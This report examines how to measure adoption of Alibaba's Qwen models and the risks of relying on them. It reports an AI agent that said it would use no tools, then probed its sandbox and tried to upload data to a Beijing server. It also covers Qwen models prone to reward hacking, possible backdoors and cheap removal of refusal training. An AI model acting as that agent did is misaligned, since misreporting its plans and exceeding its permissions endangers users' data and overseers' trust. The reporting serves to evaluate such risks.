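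## Derivatives, inference tokens and size-adjusted downloads as measures of adoption

Developers build most new derivatives from Qwen models, and researchers used Qwen in more papers in the first half of 2026 than they did any other open-weight family. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models, DeepSeek's models process far more text than Qwen's.

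### Derivatives

A derivative, or modified version of a model, is better evidence than a download that somebody chose the original. Automated tests can download a model thousands of times but rarely publish a derivative, which usually takes data, computing time and some thought to make.

Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the Hub's base_model label, where publishers name the model they started from. They count a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on their list of tracked models. They leave out GGUF and MLX copies because these convert a model to run on a personal computer rather than develop it further.

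By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Llama's at 44% in August 2024, but Llama's had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Chinese developers together had 70% that month, so DeepSeek and Qwen's other Chinese rivals accounted for only about one percentage point. DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that few people can afford to train them further.

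The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen's share has been 40% or more since May 2025 and is growing slowly. Even 40% would be about four times the share of Llama or Gemma.

An earlier jump in Qwen's share, in June 2024, was mostly spam that got past the five-download filter. A bot that requests files from every repository needs only six visits to lift a derivative over the threshold. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that the jump was mostly spam, but they date Qwen's rise to "primary choice as a base model" to the same month. That date is probably too early, because by their own account Meta led in the second half of 2024.

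Derivative counts are also somewhat biased towards small models. A student who trains Qwen3-0.6B with 20 different settings and uploads every result can add 20 derivatives, while a bank that adapts a large DeepSeek model and keeps it private adds none. The counts also omit models whose publishers leave the base_model label blank.

#### Why the published totals differ

Several totals for Qwen derivatives appeared during 2026, and they range from 113,000 to 300,000.

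| Published | Qwen derivatives | Counted by | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| January 2026 | over 200,000 | not stated, in KrASIA | not stated |
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Hugging Face | derivatives of the Qwen family |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | Hugging Face | all models that tag Qwen |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face | derivatives on the Hub |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba | not stated |
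| November 2026 | over 170,000 | Hugging Face | derivatives on the Hub |

Ghosh and colleagues found over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than Google and Meta had combined. The total passed 200,000 when they included every model tagged Qwen, a tag that publishers can add without naming a parent model. Both March figures come from the same article, so growth can't explain the difference between them.

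Alibaba's figure of 300,000 probably comes from a similarly broad count. Hugging Face's narrower count grew by about a third between March and August. If its broader count grew at the same rate, it would have reached roughly 270,000 by August. Copies on ModelScope could easily account for the difference.

Hugging Face's narrower figures also suggest that growth has slowed, from about 250 new Qwen derivatives a day between March and August to about 170 a day between August and the end of November. The slowdown is uncertain because the March and November numbers are rounded and Hugging Face may not have used the same method each time.

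These totals are not comparable with the 69% because they include everything published since 2023, whereas the 69% is a share of one month's new derivatives.

### Inference tokens

Inference means running a trained model. Companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token, so they have records of how much text each model processes. When a million people use a single hosted copy, the token count reflects how much they use it, while the download count barely changes.

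The Interconnects reader who objected to download counts suggested OpenRouter's figures as an alternative. Lambert replied that downloads were "still one of the best metrics we have" and was unsure whether OpenRouter's data would be useful for open models. The ATOM Report later included OpenRouter's data.

In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. Xiaomi's tokens came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that was only a month old and had few downloads on the Hub. Lambert and Brand don't state Qwen's share, but all Chinese developers together had 72.7%, which leaves about 14% for Qwen and the other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

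These percentages cover only the ten open models with the most tokens each month, so they understate the share of developers whose usage is spread across many models. If the tenth model processed 100 billion tokens, a developer with six models at 90 billion each would have a share of zero, despite processing 540 billion in total. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because its models had dropped out of the top ten, though some people still used them.

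*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, added up the tokens for all versions of each developer's open models. From November 2024 to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.59 trillion and Llama's 3.96 trillion. Qwen came second, with 17% of the total for the ten developers listed, compared with DeepSeek's 43%.

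#### Qwen's share in late 2026

OpenRouter's traffic then grew about 25-fold in a year. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, Qwen ranked sixth among all developers with 4.7% of text requests, according to OpenRouter. DeepSeek ranked first with 26.5%. These shares include requests to closed models, some of which are Alibaba's.

A developer's share of requests can differ greatly from its share of tokens, because some requests are much longer than others. Tencent had only 1.8% of requests that week, but its Hy4 preview model processed 9 trillion tokens in a week at about the same time. No Qwen model reached the 5.19 trillion tokens needed for the top ten in that period, so Qwen's share of tokens was probably below its 4.7% share of requests.

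Even if the two shares were equal, Qwen would have had only about 6% of open-model tokens, well below its 17% of the leading developers' total a year earlier. This estimate is based on the 73% of OpenRouter's tokens that open models processed in early November. Four DeepSeek models processed 36% of all OpenRouter tokens in the week to 1 November, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a weekly column on a Chinese technology site.

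Qwen hadn't returned to the top ten by early December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which appeared on the list of new models, processed 501 billion tokens in a week. DeepSeek's most popular model processed 77.8 trillion in the same week, about 155 times as many, though the Qwen model may not have been available for the whole week.

#### What OpenRouter misses

OpenRouter's rankings cover only traffic that passes through its own service, as its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) points out. They leave out requests that customers send directly to a model's developer. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that they also exclude cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own machines.

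Those gaps probably cause OpenRouter's data to undercount Qwen more than most model families, because people can run Qwen's small models on a laptop and Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its own cloud. OpenRouter also misses some use of DeepSeek, which sells direct access to its models, but few people can run DeepSeek's largest models at home.

Automated use inflates token counts as well as download counts. An AI agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, resending its instructions, files and earlier results each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. At those averages, an agent that makes 40 requests uses as many tokens as nearly 1,000 requests from people.

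By November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. OpenRouter identifies agents by behaviour, such as short gaps between requests and frequent tool use, so a person may be closely supervising some of them. A model family that developers use mostly for short jobs, such as labelling documents, will look small in token counts next to one they use for programming agents.

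Prices also affect the rankings. MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion after MiniMax began charging for it, a fall of 55%, according to DoNews. Since OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, a single month of data is weak evidence of lasting adoption. Tencent's Hy4 preview led the weekly ranking in early September but had dropped out of the top ten by early December.

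#### Tokens and revenue

Open models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter but receive a minority of customers' spending. Their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of spending. These figures imply that a token from a closed model cost roughly eight to ten times as much on average as one from an open model.

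The move towards open models extends beyond OpenRouter. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that these models processed 56% of tokens in August on a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel. The average price per token fell by 23.2%.

Spending is a better guide than tokens to how much customers value a model's work, but it is a poor measure of open-model adoption. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop pays Alibaba nothing, and when a cloud company sells access to an open model, the money may go to that company rather than the developer. Open models can therefore have a low share of revenue even if many people use them.

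### Downloads adjusted for size and age

Lambert and Brand created the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare new models with others of similar size. Raw totals favour old models, which have had longer to collect downloads, and small ones. The formula is

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

where:

- m is the model and t is the number of days since its release.
- D(m, t) is the model's cumulative downloads after t days.
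- b is its size class, such as 1–5 billion parameters.
- C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in that class at the same age.

A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked one. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The tenth-highest count in its class at that age was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 2.4 million / 500,000, or about 4.8.

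To find the tenth-highest count at a given age, Lambert and Brand start with 20 leading models in each class and compare those that have reached that age. They use tenth place because one very popular model can greatly raise an average. Fewer models have reached the later ages, so the tenth-highest count can fall from one age to the next even though no model has lost downloads. When that happens, they keep the earlier, higher figure.

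Models with almost the same number of downloads can have very different size-adjusted scores. After 180 days, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 21.5 million downloads and DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text in images, had 21.4 million. GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 and DeepSeek OCR scored 2.3, because the threshold was about 1.1 million downloads in the larger model's size class and 9.3 million in the smaller one's.

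| Model | Size class | Downloads at 30 days | RAM at 30 days | RAM at 60 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 2.4 million | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 1–5B | 4.3 million | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 5.0 million | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Nvidia Nemotron Nano 3 | 10–50B | 1.1 million | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 1.5 million | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250B | 2.7 million | 13.1 | 13.7 |
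| Nvidia Nemotron Super 120B | 100–250B | 3.1 million | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 2.2 million | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5 | Over 250B | 4.4 million | 20.2 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Over 250B | 1.4 million | 6.4 | 7.7 |

All four Qwen3.5 models did well, which is unusual for releases of such different sizes. But only the 35-billion-parameter model led its size class at 60 days among the recent releases Lambert and Brand selected. RAM therefore gives a less one-sided picture than total downloads, and it makes successful American models easier to notice, since OpenAI and Nvidia have released far fewer models than Alibaba.

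RAM scores individual models, so it can't show which family leads overall. It may also undervalue Qwen's small models, because they compete mainly with each other. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in the 1–5B class are Qwen's, and their popularity means a new Qwen model needs more downloads to score well. GPT-OSS 120B had much weaker competition in its class.

#### Errors that remain

RAM still uses the Hub's download counts, which include repeated version checks and automated tests. Comparing models of the same size removes some of the distortion, since automated tests tend to use small models. It doesn't correct for tests that mostly use one particular model, such as a program's default.

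The typical download gap between small and large models is smaller than the gap in total downloads. Among the ten most downloaded models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters has about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion, according to the ATOM Project's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*. A few extremely popular small models account for much of the remaining gap in totals, and the project says automated testing is one way a model becomes that popular.

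RAM compares models at the same age but not on the same date, so the Hub's growth probably raises the scores of recent models, including all those in the table. Total downloads of the tracked models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, which gave a model released in 2026 a much larger audience in its first month than one released in 2024.

Early scores can also be misleading. The ATOM Project presents RAM as a way to tell within 30 to 90 days whether a model is likely to become exceptionally important. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.59 at 90 days, before its downloads jumped. By late May, when it was almost 180 days old, it had 16 million downloads. The 180-day threshold for its class was about 1.1 million, so its score would have been around 15. Either the early score failed to predict a major success or automated traffic made the model look like one, and RAM alone isn't enough to tell which.

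Since August 2026, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* has offered RAM scores alongside models' use on OpenRouter, which makes it easier to spot a model with many downloads but little hosted use, or the reverse.

### Likes

Users like a model on Hugging Face to show approval or to find it again later. Likes avoid the main fault of download counts, which is that routine software tests inflate them. But likes measure attention rather than use, since a user can like a model without running it.

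Qwen has recently done well on likes, with nearly 19,000 for Qwen3.8-27B. However, Ghosh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 was the most-liked model in spring 2026. They warn that likes don't always reflect usage.

Likes and downloads often rank models differently. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the two measures for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no consistent relationship. They used all-time likes but only 30 days of downloads, which may have weakened the correlation, since an old model can keep its likes after people stop downloading it.

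Likes are also too rare to be of much use in measuring the adoption of ordinary models. Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models left after removing recent and very small repositories, and only 7% of those had two or more likes.

### Research papers

In August 2026, Llama still led Qwen on one simple measure of research interest, the share of AI papers that mention each model in the title or abstract. Among AI papers posted to the research-sharing site arXiv between 1 July and 24 August, 1.92% mentioned Llama and 1.30% mentioned Qwen. Llama's share had peaked at 2.66% in late 2024. These figures come from Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report based on a search of 277,735 papers.

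Mentioning a model in an abstract doesn't show that the researchers used it, and most papers don't list every model they use there. The name "Llama" can also be misleading, because llama.cpp is a program that runs many other model families, including Qwen.

Studies of full papers measure adoption better. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for model names, then trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that identified use was right about 89% of the time in tests.

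| Papers from January to June 2026 | Used Qwen | Used Llama | Used DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers using one model family | 22.0% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Papers using several families | 62.1% | 41.3% | 26.2% |

Papers that use only one model family are better evidence of preference, because the researchers had to choose. Papers that use several often compare models, so they may include Qwen simply because readers expect it. In the single-family papers, Qwen accounted for half of all open-weight choices. OpenAI's GPT models, most of them closed, were more common than Qwen in both groups.

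Much of Qwen's lead in research comes from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Hub download counts may miss some of this use, since researchers in mainland China often download models elsewhere.

A November 2026 audit, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al.), seems to contradict these results. It examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, and found Meta's models in 15,126 of them and Qwen in 8,788. Google's Gemma 4 listed the models used in each paper, and a repeat with Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answers 96.7% of the time.

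The difference is mostly due to the periods covered. Dong and colleagues added up papers from 2018 to June 2026, so Llama benefits from the years before Qwen became popular. Published papers also lag behind current practice, because results may appear many months after researchers finish their experiments. Dunivin's 2026 figures are better evidence of what researchers use now, and they show Qwen clearly ahead of Llama.

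### Do the other measures match downloads?

Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data they examined are "strongly correlated" with downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. The country data fit the claim about trends well. China's share of downloads, new derivatives and OpenRouter tokens rose sharply in 2025, and the American share of tokens and derivatives fell.

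It holds less well for individual families. The table ranks five developers by downloads in early 2026 and by OpenRouter tokens in the year to November 2025.

| Developer | Rank by downloads | Rank by tokens | Difference squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta (Llama) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For five developers, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24), or 0.7. Wu and colleagues use 0.7 as the lower limit for a strong correlation, so the claim just meets their threshold. But five developers are too few to establish much, and a different developer still comes first on each measure.

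In January 2026, Xiaomi ranked second by tokens despite few downloads, while Llama ranked second by downloads but had no model in OpenRouter's top ten. Qwen had at most 14% of the tokens, compared with 59% of December's downloads among the nine developers in Lambert and Brand's chart. The time periods and groups of developers don't match exactly, but the gap is too large to call the distributions of tokens and downloads similar.

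Derivative counts match download counts much more closely, though the two aren't independent, because people usually download a model before they train it further. Both measures also favour small models. OpenRouter is a more independent check because its customers don't need to download anything. For the same reason, Qwen can lead on the Hub and trail on OpenRouter without either count being wrong.

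## What reliance on Qwen means for researchers, companies and governments

Researchers use Qwen heavily, often as the only model family in a paper, so its peculiarities could distort what they learn about language models in general. If Qwen responds unusually to training, a method that works on Qwen may fail on other models, and readers of a Qwen-only paper would have no way to tell.

### Training on random rewards

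In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Lambert, reported such a peculiarity. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Normally a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The researchers changed only what earned the reward.

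Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
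| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised accuracy to about 71%, and rewarding wrong answers raised it slightly more. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with most of these rewards. Llama 3 models and Ai2's OLMo 2 mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewards had nothing to do with correctness, although OLMo 2 clearly improved when it was rewarded for correct answers.

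The researchers also tried two methods that other teams had published. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain on other model families. This is the most direct evidence that conclusions drawn from Qwen may not apply to other models.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen

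Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. After training on spurious rewards, the share with code rose from 65% to over 90%. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert concludes that much of the training simply gets the model to use code more often.

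More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain from random rewards, so the answers themselves must have become more accurate too. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% to 90% code would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, to 57.6%. Using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain.

Random rewards can also, surprisingly, push a model in a particular direction. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far a training update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% has a lower limit of 72% and an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the decreases, so overall the token becomes more likely. Training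 therefore strengthens whatever the model already tended to do, which helps only if that tendency was good.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, gives two rival explanations. One is contamination, in which the model had already seen the test problems in its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math.

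Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. They also tested the model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were newer than the training data of every model in the study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The other rival explanation is that random rewards help strong models of any family. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to guide training, and they found gains in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggests that the effect of random rewards isn't unique to Qwen. Its researchers trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

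Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more simply that such studies measure gains from starting scores that are too low. They say training should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to wording that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gave it a high score before training.

Researchers still dispute the causes, but each explanation is a reason to test new methods on a second model family and on problems newer than the models. These tests matter most for claims that a new kind of reward works. The basic method of rewarding correct answers also helped OLMo 2, so the study doesn't undermine everything researchers have learned from Qwen. A shared model also makes it easier to compare methods.

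Reliance on Qwen can also skew safety research. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A study that used only Qwen could therefore make reward hacking look more common than it is.

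### Does a local Qwen model send data to Alibaba?

Running Qwen on one's own computer doesn't in itself send data to Alibaba, because the weights can't open a network connection by themselves. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes Lambert making this point. Lambert adds that many companies still can't use Qwen because it comes from China, even when their technical staff know that the weights can't send data by themselves.

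These companies have some reason for caution, because they can't tell from the weights how Alibaba trained the model. For example, it could have learned to add security holes to the code it writes, and inspecting the weights can't conclusively rule that out. But the same is true of any open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data private, including Llama and Gemma. Nobody appears to have found a deliberately planted backdoor in Qwen.

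The assurance about data also weakens when Qwen runs as an agent that can execute commands on an internet-connected computer. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere described asking the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage account in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test computer had no outside connection.

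Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought a leftover was more likely, and the details support them. The string was only a placeholder, whereas a model built to steal data would presumably have tried to send real data. The same prompt also produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. Alibaba had not commented by the next day, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

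The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. But a company whose agents made a million calls a day could see up to ten attempts a day if its work resembled Cohere's tests. Blocking connections to unapproved servers would stop these attempts, whichever model the company used.

Nick Frosst of Cohere, which sells competing models, warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). He was generalizing from one incident with one model to a family of more than 460. Cornelißen notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was downloaded over three million times in about two months, but the number of people at risk depends on how many run it as an agent with open internet access.

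### What derivatives inherit

Anyone who builds on Qwen starts with its parameters, so some of its faults could pass into the more than 170,000 derivatives on the Hub. In a November report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) make the stronger claim that each product built on such a model carries "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing its origin. Only testing can show whether a particular behaviour survives further training, and little such testing seems to exist for Qwen.

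Developers in Uganda fine-tuned Qwen3 to make a chatbot for local languages. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the research group China Media Project found the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

The narratives about China very probably came from Qwen, since Ugandan developers had little reason to add them. The softened criticism is harder to trace. Qwen may have learned to soften criticism of governments in general, or the chatbot may have learned this from the Ugandan training material. Researchers could test this by training a model from another family on the same material.

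Other traits are easy to remove. The House report cites a test on the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. About $4,400 of extra work cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Alibaba's safety training may therefore not survive when a company fine-tunes Qwen. Further training might also remove political bias, but that would need a separate test.

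*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, was funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and includes a case study of Qwen. It raises concerns about both the export of Chinese information control and easy access to dangerous information. A model can censor political topics and still give out dangerous information, because political censorship and protection against misuse come from different parts of its training.

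| Concern | Evidence from Qwen | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias in derivatives | The Ugandan chatbot | Original Chinese models show similar bias |
| Sending data out | One blocked attempt by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Possible for any agent with internet access |
| Less secure code when a prompt mentions sensitive politics | Unclear | Researchers found it in some Chinese models |
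| Cheap removal of safeguards | Likely, but the cited test used another model | Demonstrated on Zhipu's model |
| A planted backdoor | None known | Possible in any open-weight model |

### Departures from the Qwen team

Companies that rely on Qwen also depend on Alibaba to keep improving it, and several senior Qwen researchers left in early 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Hui Binyuan, who specialised in coding, left in January. Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen project since 2022, submitted his resignation on 3 March, according to TechNode (2026). The team had released its small Qwen3.5 models the day before. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left at about the same time as Lin.

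Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, approved Lin's resignation on 5 March and said the company would continue its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026).

It isn't clear why Lin left. Alibaba was reorganising Tongyi Lab, the division that builds Qwen. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) suspected, but had not confirmed, that the company had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* mentions rumours that Alibaba had forced Lin out. The Chinese news site 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted a resignation, which doesn't rule out pressure to resign.

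Alibaba released an open Qwen3.6 model in April and Qwen3.8-Max in August. These dates don't show the delay of at least six months to a year that an investor told 36Kr could result from losing the whole group. The April model may have been nearly finished when Lin left, so the August release is better evidence that the remaining team could still produce large models.

### Alibaba's changing release policy

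Alibaba has been less consistent about opening its strongest models. In 2026 it released the weights of its largest Qwen3.5 model and Qwen3.8-Max but kept Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen4-Max closed. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, 2026). The weights were out by 14 August, when Alibaba also opened the smaller Qwen3.8-27B (Yicai, *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型*, 2026). For Qwen4-Max, it promised only smaller open versions (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

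Alibaba hasn't raised the price of its flagship model since it stopped publishing the weights. It charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, and 25% less for Qwen4-Max. But if Alibaba raises the price of Qwen4-Max, customers who build on it can't switch to another host, as they could with Qwen3.8-Max, whose published weights let other cloud companies host it.

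Licences are changing too. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan for Alibaba to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from the next open-weight Qwen. Companies had generally paid nothing to run most of Alibaba's open models in their own data centres. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out later that month under a "Qwen Community License", while Qwen4-35B-A3B returned to the more permissive Apache 2.0.

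Models that people have already downloaded will keep running even if Alibaba stops releasing new ones, and the Apache licence is perpetual. But the models' knowledge would become outdated, and their users would miss later improvements in quality and efficiency. How much this matters in practice depends on how hard it would be to move to another model family.

The food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. This suggests that switching takes real effort but is manageable, at least for a company with a large engineering staff.

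### The House report's comparison with Huawei

The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, fear a more serious form of dependence. They argue that Chinese AI models are spreading in the same way as network equipment from Huawei and ZTE did, and will give Beijing similar influence. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well. By the time the government acted, it was in use across the country, and Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

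There is good evidence that American companies use these models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. According to The Wire China (2025), Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT because it was "fast and cheap". DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

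The comparison is weaker on removal, because replacing software in a few months is much easier than sending engineers to thousands of mobile phone masts. The chairmen answer that models are harder to find than equipment, because developers can rename them and build them into other products. Anysphere, for example, built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot AI model, and this became public only after an outside developer identified it. A company that doesn't know it uses Qwen can't plan to replace it. This is a strong argument for requiring suppliers to disclose which models they use, but it doesn't show that those models are dangerous.

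The argument also holds only if China's government could exploit the dependence. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that Chinese developers are subject to the country's National Intelligence Law. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that wide adoption gives the Communist Party leverage and can embed its ideology abroad even if Beijing does nothing. But Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. Its influence would come mainly through future models, which it could restrict or ask developers to alter. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The harm would depend on whether customers could find a similar model elsewhere.

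### Download figures as evidence

The House report cites Hugging Face's estimate that Chinese models had 41% of downloads over a year as evidence of how widely Americans use those models. The figure can't show this by itself because it counts downloads worldwide, and it isn't clear which models Hugging Face included. The records from Airbnb and DoorDash are much better evidence, although three companies are too few to show how common such use is.

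Fedasiuk calls Qwen the world's largest provider of open models, citing over 700 million downloads. The figure is reasonable evidence that Qwen ranks first among open language models on the Hub. It doesn't show how many organisations use Qwen or would struggle without it, which matters more for an argument about security. Fedasiuk also says Chinese models made up 30% of "global AI workloads" by the end of 2025. Public token counts cover only particular services, so the worldwide share is presumably an extrapolation.

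*Two Loops*, published in March 2026 by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, uses Qwen's position on Hugging Face to make a different argument. Like Rai, it describes a loop in which wide use leads to better models, which lead to wider use. Qwen's high share of new derivatives shows that developers build on its models, but it is less clear that their improvements return to Alibaba, since a company can keep its modified version private.

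### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The House report makes 12 recommendations. They include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. Other proposals include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The recommendations come from two Republican chairmen and don't bind anyone unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

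The US government has not imposed a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, over allegations that Chinese companies copied American models by training on their outputs. Zhipu was already on the list. A Jamestown Foundation analysis finds that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The proposed bar avoids part of this difficulty because the government can set conditions for its own suppliers without controlling who downloads a file.

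A restriction on suppliers would do little to stop attackers, because criminals won't follow federal contracting rules. The chairmen cite reports that a hacker used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The restriction makes more sense as protection against hidden faults in models the government relies on, but the evidence for such faults in Qwen is still limited.

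### The case for open weights

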